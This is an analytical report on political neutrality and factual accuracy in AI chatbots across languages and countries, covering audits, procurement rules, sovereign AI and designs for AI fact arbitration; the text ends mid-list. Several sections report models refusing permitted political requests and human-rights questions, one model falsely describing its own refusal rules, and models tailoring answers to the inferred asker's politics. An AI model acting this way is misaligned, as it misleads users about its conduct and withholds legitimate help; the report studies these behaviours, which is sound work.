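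The study also looked for omissions. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked whether each description mentioned things like war crimes or contributions to human rights. If enough models mentioned something about a person, the researchers expected the others to mention it too, and counted its absence as "soft censorship". But agreement between models is a weak standard of truth. If most of them had been trained on the same English-language text, a Chinese model could be penalised for omitting a disputed accusation, and an accusation that every model omitted would go unnoticed.

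Tests of DeepSeek on Chinese politics found both refusals and official narratives. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT on geopolitical questions in early 2025. DeepSeek answered 12 of the questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China and whether China is a democracy, only with a stock suggestion to change the subject. By Noels and colleagues' rule, such identical replies point to a filter. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) tested DeepSeek on Estonia's security and reported that the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" (quoted by Cook in an article for the think tank CEPA). An intelligence service has its own interests, so this finding deserves less weight than a test that others can repeat.

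Messing's 2026 rerun of the state media study, which used current models, helps separate the effect of language from that of the model's origin. Every model gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, wherever its developer was based. Of the nine models compared in each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both, and even its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Asking in English seems to reduce the slant in American models but does not remove it from DeepSeek's answers.

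On Ukraine, by contrast, DeepSeek's English answers were sound and only its Russian ones favoured Russia's position. A likely explanation is that Chinese regulation covers Chinese politics in any language, while nobody required DeepSeek to take Russia's side and it picked up the wording of Russian text. Western models can pick up such wording too, so a chatbot's country of origin probably matters most for questions about that country's government.

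The effect of language extends beyond China. Messing looked at 38 countries that are each home to more than 70% of the speakers of their language, so that each language could stand for one country's media. The less free a country's press, the more favourably current models described its government in the local language compared with English. The correlation was very strong (−0.89), but press freedom is also linked to wealth and to the amount of text online, and either could contribute. The study measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer may contain no false statements.

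### How broadcasters rated news answers in 18 countries

Most people ask chatbots about ordinary news far more often than about propaganda. In an EBU and BBC study, 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, largely because of Gemini, which had significant ones in 72% of its answers. Every other assistant was below 25%. The table shows how much the results varied across 23 sets of ratings, one for each broadcaster and language.

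| Significant problem with | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

The EBU and BBC warn that they did not design the study to compare countries or languages. Each set contains only about 120 answers, so the results would vary somewhat by chance. But if the answers had been equally good everywhere and the journalists equally strict, all 23 sets would normally have fallen between roughly 36% and 54%. The actual range is more than twice as wide, so either the quality of the answers or the strictness of the journalists differed between sets. As with the expert ratings from 15 countries, the results don't show which.

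Counting the answers that contained no link to a source avoids this problem because it requires no judgement. These answers were significantly less common in English than in the full set of languages, so English speakers can more easily check what the assistant says, even where the answers are equally accurate.

The study's most striking example is the question "Is Trump starting a trade war?" ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it mainly targeted the European Union. The EBU and BBC present this as different "facts" for different users. That may be right, but the broadcasters used different assistants, and each asked its assistant to draw on the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Those differences alone could explain the contrast. There were tariffs on all of these places, so the error in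 each answer was mostly its claim about the main target. A Canadian and a Belgian who compared their answers would still have reason to wonder whether the assistants were telling each of them what seemed most relevant at home.

Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because AI assistants use their journalism and draw away their readers. But some of the errors they found are hard to dispute. In Radio-Canada's tests, for example, Copilot presented as fact the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs, although several economists had refuted it. The assistants may also have improved a good deal since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

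### What tests of political leaning can add

A model that favours higher taxes may still report the current tax rate correctly. Studies of models' opinions are therefore weak evidence about factual neutrality, though some are indirectly relevant.

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on Danish "candidate tests", questionnaires that match voters with politicians. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen article about the study, reports that all the models landed at or left of the centre. The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre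 or the Denmark Democrats first.

A general lean to the left wouldn't explain why Liberal Alliance did so well. Unlike the questionnaire, the matching task is partly factual, because a voter's answers can be closer to one party's positions than to another's. If a model is given the answers of a typical Venstre candidate and never suggests Venstre, it has probably got the party's positions wrong. Brandl points out that most chatbots learned mainly from English-language text, so a lack of information about Danish politics could explain this as easily as political preference, though the effect on the party that loses recommendations would be the same.

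Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Mistral Large, on parties and leaders in the United States and India. They gave the models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the name and asked which was more logically plausible. Democrats received 600 positive associations and Republicans 48. In India the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations, a pattern that an American left-right scale would not have shown and that suggests the models treat the BJP as the most prominent party.

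However, the prompts gave no evidence for either sentence, so the only neutral response was to refuse or to say that they were equally plausible. The method also exaggerates small leanings. A model that found one sentence slightly more plausible, and always chose the more plausible one, would pick the same party every time and look completely biased. The results show which way the models lean without evidence, which doesn't establish what they would say about a documented corruption case.

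In the third study, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The Board sent all the requests in English from an Australian internet address. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of requests about the second. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

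| Model | Refused, places that permit criticism | Refused, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A model's country of origin again explains little, since DeepSeek's gap is about the same as that of two American models. The report's separate figures for Taiwan contradict some of those in the table (in one place Gemini 3 Flash refuses a quarter of the requests about Taiwan), so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for single models. Local laws don't explain everything either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The models may have learned to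 treat certain subjects as sensitive regardless of local law.

Some of the caution about writing flyers may be reasonable, since a protester in Thailand risks prison, and a refusal is not a factual error. The explanations were worse than the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, and its stated reason was that it made no such material about "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote one against Donald Trump in all five attempts. Its account of its own rules was therefore false, and a Turkish user could not discover this without testing other countries.

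### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

The audits of opinion share the assumption that a model would give anyone else the same answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They checked whether each model's answers to 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They then repeated the test, changing only a sentence about who was asking.

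When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and dropped to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed almost nothing. The rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one on the study's main measure, which is based on how far the model's answers are from each party's.

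Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had already guessed that a left-leaning person was asking. Before some questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, as the Oversight Board also found. Part of the asymmetry also arises because a model that already sides with Democrats has little room to move further left. Still, the drop for conservatives is far too large to fit the idea that each model has one fixed political position.

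These were questions of opinion, and the conservative version ("As a conservative Republican, I want your view") could be read as a request to answer as a conservative would. Models may change their answers to suit the user much less on matters of fact. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, none of the three models moved towards false balance when users were sceptical about science.

This result may complicate comparisons between countries, because a question in Russian suggests a Russian reader even when it comes from Kyiv or Tallinn. DeepSeek's Russian answers about the war could reflect the Russian text it was trained on, or they could be tailored to please a Russian reader. To find out which, researchers could ask in Russian as someone who lives in Kyiv, and in English as someone who lives in Moscow. If the answers varied with the language, the training text would be the likelier cause,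 and filtering like Tilde's might help. If they varied with the stated city, better text would not be enough, because the model could already answer correctly but would be changing its answers to suit the reader.

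## How do governments and AI companies define neutrality, and who believes them?

A developer that wants its model to give everyone the same facts must first decide what counts as a neutral answer. Governments increasingly want to influence that decision because they buy AI systems, regulate them or worry about foreign ones. One model is unlikely to meet all their standards, and whoever applies a standard usually has a stake in the result.

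### What American purchasing rules require

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

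The first principle is close to factual neutrality, but the second is one-sided because the only dogma it names is one that American conservatives object to. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of DEI, yet whether people have unconscious biases is partly an empirical question. A model that reported the research on it accurately could satisfy the first principle and still draw a complaint under the second.

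The order gives three examples of bad behaviour by AI models. One model drew the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex, which was a factual error. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which was unequal treatment that swapping the groups would reveal. A third said nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is an odd value judgment. A liberal could accept the first two complaints and still notice that all three concern left-leaning bias.

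The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Its director's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests if they think the planned use calls for them, so not every vendor has to measure political bias. According to the memo, agencies will sometimes need comparisons between languages.

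A vendor could therefore meet the minimum without testing for a slant. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is a little too strong, because Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

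Individual agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), a letter to purchasing staff with the same title as the memo, introduced a contract clause. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for this, where feasible with *prompt pairs* (two requests that differ only in the political side they favour). The department judges whether a contractor has failed. If so, it allows time for repairs and can then withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

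This definition is more even-handed than the order's because it does not single out any ideology. But "viewpoint" is too broad for factual questions. The belief that unemployment rose when it fell is a viewpoint, and a truthful answer disfavours it. Read literally, the clause's accuracy requirement conflicts with its neutrality requirement whenever one side has the facts wrong. Officials will probably not read it that way, but a politician with a grievance might.

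The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, narrowed its definition over two drafts. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* reports that a March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, and that a June draft required contractors to ensure compliance. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June draft also prohibited contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

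Companies objected. One trade group wrote that contractors who only pass on other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software industry association BSA asked the agency to use widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed ones.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Of the American texts, this is the closest to factual neutrality. But the government may still run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content"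 and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem, so the final clause gives the agency more discretion.

The clause is agency policy for now, and a formal rule is still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon has kept the older language. Its 20 October memo treats compliance with both of the order's principles as mandatory and gives purchasing staff template contract wording they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to several agencies can therefore face different definitions of neutrality.

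### Approved values and approved origins

China's standard requires AI models to take a side on some questions and does not call for political neutrality. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several Chinese ministries issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to "adhere to the core socialist values" and not to incite subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system.

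Services for the public have to go through a security review. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, an earlier draft would have required a review of every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped the fines and required companies to take effective measures towards the goals rather than meet them in every case. The American agency made a similar change when it replaced "ensure" with "reasonable efforts". Both governments probably did this because no developer can guarantee what a language model will write.

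Russia may soon judge AI models by where they come from. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026), by a researcher at King's College London, reported in July that the Russian government had begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such a ban would apply regardless of a model's answers, so it would outlaw a Western model that described the war in Ukraine accurately but not a Russian one that repeated the Kremlin's account of Bucha.

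Other governments want *sovereign AI*, which a state builds, hosts or controls to avoid depending on foreign models. According to Asmolov, declarations by the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2024 and 2025 called for national models to counter Western dominance. European policymakers have also taken up the idea, though democracies usually aim to protect users' autonomy and limit the power of large technology companies.

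| Government or group | What it asks for | Who judges | What a model that fails can face | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal purchases only) | Truthful answers and no partisan slant, in differing words | The agency that buys the model | Time to correct it, then suspension or loss of the contract | In force; the central memo expires in December 2027 |
| China (services for the public) | Core socialist values and no incitement against the state | The state | Failing its security review | Issued in July 2023 |
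| Russia | A model that is not Western | The state | A ban | In drafting, as of July 2026 |
| BRICS | National models that reduce Western dominance | Each member state | No common penalty | Declarations of 2024 and 2025 |
| Europe | Less dependence on foreign companies | Mostly undecided | No agreed test of answers | Policy debate |

American officials also make a version of the sovereignty argument. In its letter, the Department of Energy tells staff to prioritize American-developed AI. Vought's optional list includes any training outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. An official in Washington who worries that European rules have shaped a model has much the same concern as an official in Brasília who worries about American assumptions.

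### The case for local control

Supporters of sovereign AI point out that every model reflects the text, human raters and laws of the place that produced it. They argue that a model built in California from mostly English text treats American assumptions as neutral and other people's as local peculiarities. A country that relies on such a model, they say, lets a foreign company decide what its citizens learn about their own history, and can neither inspect the model nor correct it. According to Asmolov, the BRICS countries present national models as a moral safeguard against cultural homogenisation and "epistemic inequality", in which some societies' knowledge counts for less than others'.

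A good deal of evidence supports the diagnosis. Chatbots described French secularism without mentioning France's laws on religious symbols, and some never ranked certain Danish parties first. An American developer may not notice either fault and has little commercial reason to look for it.

Local control can make an AI system's answers more accurate, but it can also be used to censor them. Suppose a foreign chatbot gives a hypothetical country's unemployment rate as 5.8% without noting that the official survey leaves out seasonal farm workers, who make up a tenth of the workforce. A local team could improve the answer by adding the statistical office's notes. A ministry could also require that the model never mention the farm workers, because their unemployment is embarrassing. Both could call the change a correction of foreign bias. A reasonable way to detect censorship is to check whether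 the national model still reports figures that embarrass the people who control it.

By that check, local knowledge is easier to defend than local control over the answers. A country can open its archives to developers, pay historians to write test questions and publish the results without letting a ministry decide the answers. Building a model closer to home doesn't guarantee better answers either. France's Mistral models did worse than a Chinese model in the Estonian benchmark on Russian propaganda, though that test covered only one subject.

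### Asmolov's fear of separate national truths

Asmolov argues that national AI models and state-run fact-checking will together destroy the shared basis of fact. He starts with fact-checking, whose format anyone can now copy. Russia's state-backed project War on Fakes uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the government and dismiss the rest as manipulation. The state also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network.

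A correct fact-check can support a false conclusion. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime correctly identified protest images that had been altered with AI, but presented them as proof that the protests were staged. An altered photograph of a protest doesn't show that no protest took place.

Asmolov argues that AI adds to the problem by hiding disagreement. Readers can see volunteers argue when many of them check a claim, but a language model gives one answer through a process outsiders can't follow, and people often treat that answer as neutral. This gives whoever controls the model's training text and instructions a power that no single fact-checker had. Asmolov connects this with *epistemic sovereignty*, the authority to define and legitimise knowledge within a political community. If a state owns a news agency, a model trained on its articles and the fact-checkers that consult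 the model, each can appear to confirm the others.

Asmolov expects democracies to add to the fragmentation by building models with their own assumptions. Competing systems would then give incompatible verdicts, and people would come to see fact-checking as another weapon in an information war.

The early steps of this argument are well supported, but the last is a forecast. There is little evidence yet that state fact-checkers depend on national models. The head of Russia's state news agency TASS told a forum in Beijing that the Global Fact-Checking Network "uses its experience and AI technologies to identify false information". Asmolov sensibly treats this as a statement of intent, not proof that such a system works.

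Two further points count against the forecast. A single model already gives different answers in different languages, so people can get different accounts of the facts even without national models. And a national model can cut people off from a shared account only if they have few alternatives. A Russian who can compare Yandex's assistant with Claude is much better off than one who can't, so Russia's draft ban is more dangerous than the existence of Russian models.

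The argument also groups differences in emphasis with factual contradictions. A Danish and a French model might emphasise different things about immigration but give the same figures, whereas a Russian and a Ukrainian model might give contradictory answers about who killed the people in Bucha. Researchers could measure this by asking a set of national models several hundred checkable questions and counting contradictions separately from differences in emphasis. If models from democracies seldom contradicted one another, state control would be the cause of the problem, and sovereign AI as such would be fairly harmless.

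Asmolov proposes that AI help people explore competing accounts instead of ruling them true or false. Answers would have layers that separate verified facts from contested interpretations and show the assumptions behind each. He says this is not relativism, because evidence still matters, and describes the idea as exploratory and largely untested. The layers would guard against false balance and would probably make disputes about causes and blame easier to follow, but someone would still have to decide which layer a claim belongs in. The Russian government, for example, disputes that the killings in Bucha are a verified fact.

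### How developers test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the political scientists behind the American experiment on perceived slant, compares them. Both companies gave their models a structured set of political prompts and had a model score the answers. OpenAI's test distinguishes five kinds of bias. Anthropic's goal is "even-handedness", and its report on Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, gives results for even-handedness, willingness to present opposing perspectives, and refusals. Both tests centred on American politics, so they would not show whether a model misplaces Danish parties or treats India's BJP differently from its rivals.

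Elon Musk has promised to make xAI's Grok "politically neutral", but stating that aim doesn't provide a way to test it. Some developers don't aim for neutrality. Gab, a conservative social network, for example, built its chatbot Arya to be right-leaning. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the American parties from 0 to 100, nearly all either gave both 50 or declined, while Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Giving both parties 50 is an easy way to look even-handed, but it doesn't show how a chatbot handles evidence.

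Brookings criticises both companies' tests as opaque and knows of no shared industry standard for measuring political bias. The criticism of opacity applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI published little about how it wrote its roughly 500 prompts and gave no way to reproduce the work, whereas Anthropic released its test as open-source code that others can run.

Free Systems' more basic objection is that both companies use their own models as graders. Suppose a model's answers lean 0.4 points left of where the public would put the centre. If the grading model learned from similar text and similar raters, its centre may also be 0.4 points too far left, and it will then rate the answers as neutral. The researchers' own finding supports this concern, since models' ratings of slant often differed from those of American readers.

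Their readers' ratings also give a reason not to rely on a developer's declared intentions. Among the major models available in late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok's answers as the most left-leaning, despite Musk's opposition to "woke" AI. Gemini was the only model whose answers they did not rate as noticeably left-wing. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers saw them as unslanted. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their models seem neutral, at least to Americans and on questions of value.

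Neither kind of grader measures factual neutrality, however. A test might contain 100 prompt pairs on factual matters, such as a request to show that unemployment fell under a government and a request to show that it rose. The evidence could be equally good for both sides in 70 pairs and clearly favour one side in the other 30. If the test rewards only equal treatment, a model that follows the evidence scores 70 out of 100, while a less accurate model that treats every pair as evenly balanced scores 100.

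Equal treatment suits most questions in the companies' tests because they are about contested politics. It becomes a problem when a developer or government uses the same score as evidence of how a model handles facts. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's posting of memes had harmed society more. Gemini gave too balanced an answer, replying that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Free Systems recommends that developers also test whether a model can tell questions of evidence from questions of value, and that they publish when it should stay neutral and when it should state a conclusion.

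### Would a certificate of neutrality convince the other side?

A developer could advertise that its model passed an official or company test of neutrality. The closest evidence on how people would react concerns fact-checkers and warnings about chatbots, so most of what follows is inference.

Readers who rely on a certificate are trusting whoever issued it. In the 16-country experiment on asylum claims, a public broadcaster's fact-check worked less well on people who distrusted the broadcaster, even though it cited official figures. A certificate contains much less for a sceptic to examine than a fact-check does, so its credibility probably depends even more on the issuer's reputation.

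Government certification could even do harm. Suppose a government supporter and an opponent both think a chatbot is equally likely to be fair or to favour the government. The supporter expects the government to certify 90% of fair chatbots and only 20% of those that favour it. A certificate should therefore raise the supporter's estimate that the chatbot is fair from 50% to 82%. The opponent suspects that the government certifies 90% of chatbots that favour it and only 40% of fair ones, so the same certificate should lower the opponent's estimate from 50% to 31%. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the government, but the certificate has made them disagree about a chatbot they had agreed on.

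The American rules seem likely to have this effect. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that, on the day he signed the order, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries". The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal-leaning law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Someone who shares that view could take a model's compliance as a sign that its developer had given in to the president. The warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party made its corrections less persuasive, and compliance would work in a similar way for this person. The effect would probably be smaller, because a certificate only implies a slant, while the warning stated one.

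People outside the United States have no say in how its government defines neutrality. Washington's approval of American models will hardly reassure a Brazilian official who wants a national model because American ones carry American assumptions. Approval by China's regulators would presumably impress few readers in Taiwan, but it might help on the mainland, since participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment found the National Health Commission more credible than DeepSeek, at least on vaccines.

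A company's neutrality certificate is less tied to a political party than a government's, but the company has an obvious conflict of interest. The certificate may still persuade people with no strong suspicions. Americans trusted Google's AI summaries more when they had links, even if one link was broken or invented. A certificate might well raise trust in the same way, and it would then be most effective with the people least likely to check whether the issuer deserved their trust.

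Opponents would have better reason to believe an issuer that sometimes ruled against its own interests. If an American agency suspended a model for flattering the president, or Russia's fact-checking network contradicted the Russian defence ministry, critics would have to reconsider how it makes decisions. For this to work, the issuer has to publish which models fail as well as which pass, and preferably the test questions too. Secret tests are harder for developers to game, but they leave outsiders with only the government's word for the result. The issuer could compromise by publishing each set of questions after using it, so that the government's opponents could run the test themselves and check the result.

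## Should AI models be used to settle factual disputes across political cultures?

Passing an open test may persuade people that a chatbot is generally fair, but they might still reject an answer that goes against their side. Imagine a missile hits a crowded market during a war between two invented countries, the North and the South, and kills 40 people. The South holds the town and says the North fired the missile. The North says it was a stray from the South's air defences. Within an hour, people around the world are asking a chatbot who fired it.

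To settle the question as an epistemic arbiter, the chatbot has to be accurate and hold both countries to the same standard of evidence. The losing side also has to accept the chatbot's right to decide, just as someone who loses a lawsuit can think the judgment wrong and still respect the court. Finally, people with new evidence need a way to appeal and get the verdict changed for everybody. Chatbots mostly lack this, because a user who argues with one may get it to back down, but the next person to ask will normally get the original answer.

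These requirements can conflict. If the two countries dispute 40 strikes in a year and the North carried out 30 of them, an accurate arbiter will blame the North three times as often as the South, and many Northerners will call it biased. The arbiter could win some of them over by calling ten of the North's strikes "unclear", but it would then demand stronger evidence against the North than against the South. Appeals correct mistakes, but they cause delays and favour whichever side has more volunteers to file them. Someone could screen out appeals that contain no new evidence, but the losing side would have to accept that person's authority too.

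### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible. If they are right, the losing side in a dispute would have a good excuse for rejecting any arbiter. Their reasons are that the political centre is itself a position and that the ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that nobody could confirm that an arbiter was neutral. We would have to know all the consequences of its decisions if neutrality means helping no side, or its real intentions if neutrality means not intending to help any side.

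Much of this matters less when the question is who fired a missile. There is a moderate position between high and low taxes, but none between "the North fired it" and "the South fired it". The true answer will damage one country's reputation, but that doesn't make it biased.

Values still matter. Someone has to decide which strikes to look into, whether to write "strike" or "massacre", and how strong the evidence must be before the arbiter names a culprit. An arbiter that names one at 60% certainty will accuse more innocent parties than one that waits for 95%, but it will let fewer guilty ones off. The evidence can't settle this threshold, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk.

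The reply is that an arbiter can still be neutral in its procedure. Fisher and colleagues allow that "neutrality of justification" may be possible, meaning that a rule can be justified without assuming that one view of the good life is better than another. An arbiter could meet this more modest standard by publishing its threshold in advance and applying it to both countries. Outsiders could check this by giving the arbiter the same evidence with the countries' names swapped, without needing to know its intentions or foresee the consequences.

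This is a good reply for factual disputes, and it is enough to justify using an arbiter, but it doesn't guarantee that people will accept one. The procedure depends on both sides counting fragments, videos and flight paths as evidence. Someone who trusts only their own defence ministry in wartime will reject the procedure itself, whatever the threshold.

### A verdict with sources

In the simplest design, the chatbot says what happened, how sure it is and what the evidence is. Three weeks after the strike, it might write: "The North almost certainly fired the missile. Independent investigators matched the fragments to a type that only the North uses. We don't know whether it was aiming at the market." This design has the most experimental support, since corrections with evidence change minds even among people who distrust the source.

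The main objection to using AI models to settle factual disputes is that it gives too much influence to whoever runs the model. Wrong verdicts also change what people trust, as He and colleagues found, and in the first hours after a strike there is little reliable evidence for a verdict.

The chatbot's defenders can point to its links, which let readers check the answer. Most readers won't, but it may be enough if a few do. A journalist who finds an error can expose it, provided the company keeps a public record of the chatbot's verdicts and corrects the wrong ones. The losing side could also use that record to appeal. Grok's replies on X are already public, but private chats leave no record that outsiders can examine.

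### A display of competing interpretations

Asmolov proposes that AI set out competing accounts instead of ruling on them. His proposal draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's idea of *ambivalence*, the coexistence of conflicting interpretations that resist clear classification. Bauman thought modern institutions keep trying, and failing, to eliminate ambivalence with rigid categories. Asmolov sees fact-checking as one such attempt. In a war, each side has its own fact-checkers, and their verdicts mainly give readers arguments to use against imagined opponents.

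A chatbot built on this idea might stage a debate about the strike between recognisable positions. Following a suggestion from the media scholar Shani Orgad, it would also look for what the opposing accounts share, such as the suffering of the victims. Asmolov expects authoritarian governments to find such a system harder to exploit, because it doesn't aim for a single final verdict.

Critics can accuse the design of false balance because it puts the North's story about air defences next to the investigators' findings. Asmolov responds by separating verified facts from contested interpretations.

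That answer works for the North's motives, but not for who fired the missile. Once investigators have matched the fragments, the chatbot can list the North's responsibility as a verified fact, but that is a verdict, and Northerners will object to it as they would to any other. If the chatbot lists it as a contested interpretation instead, it creates false balance. The design isn't clearly harder for governments to exploit either, because the North gains almost as much when people conclude that nobody can know who fired the missile as when they believe its story.

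To test the idea, researchers could show some people a verdict and others the display, then ask both groups to say who fired the missile and explain the other side's view. The display would be worth having if it improved the explanations without making people less accurate about who fired it.

### Declining contested questions

A chatbot could also refuse to judge the dispute. An AI company has no mandate to judge a war, and a wrong answer could inflame one. In the first hours after the strike, the most accurate answer is that nobody knows yet.

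Some chatbots have taken this approach to politics. When Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. Most of the others refused at first but answered after one or two nudges.

AI models can also be too cautious with questions that don't need it. Fisher and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought these questions called for direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided them 16.7% of the time and gave a range of views another 68.8% of the time. They point out that a refusal can do harm if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

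A more serious problem is that if a chatbot avoids contested questions, anyone can suppress a fact by contesting it. The North could keep the chatbot from answering for years by repeating its denial. A better rule would have the chatbot decide whether to answer based on the evidence, not on whether anyone objects. It would decline on the first day, say what evidence could settle the matter, and answer once investigators had reported, so declining would only postpone the verdict.

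### Several models with declared standpoints

Newspapers in many countries have open political loyalties, and readers can take them into account. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, which they call *neutrality through diversity*. No single model would have to be neutral, as long as people could compare models with different known biases. The idea follows the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win through competition. Each model could carry a "political nutrition label" describing its leanings on economic and social issues and towards the establishment, with separate labels for different countries.

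Models with declared standpoints suit disputes about values, but a pro-North model and a pro-South model that disagree about who fired the missile can't both be right. Many people would choose the one friendlier to their side, as most liberals and conservatives did in He and colleagues' experiment. Labeling a model's standpoint may not protect them, because biased models can influence even people who know about the bias, according to research cited by Fisher and colleagues. These models may also be inconsistent. When Brookings asked the right-leaning chatbot Arya each of 80 questions several times, its answers varied on 42.5% of them.

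The best defence of this design is that people learn from comparing the models. If even the pro-North model concludes that the North fired the missile, the North's supporters can't easily blame bias. But the model will only reach such conclusions reliably if its standpoint affects its values and not how it handles evidence. In that case, all the models should agree about the missile, so people don't need several of them to find out who fired it.

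### Notes that people on both sides approve

Community Notes on X leaves the decision to users. X publishes a note under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach known as *bridging*. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the main version of the rule works roughly as follows:

1. A contributor writes a short note that corrects a post or adds context. At first, only other contributors can see it.
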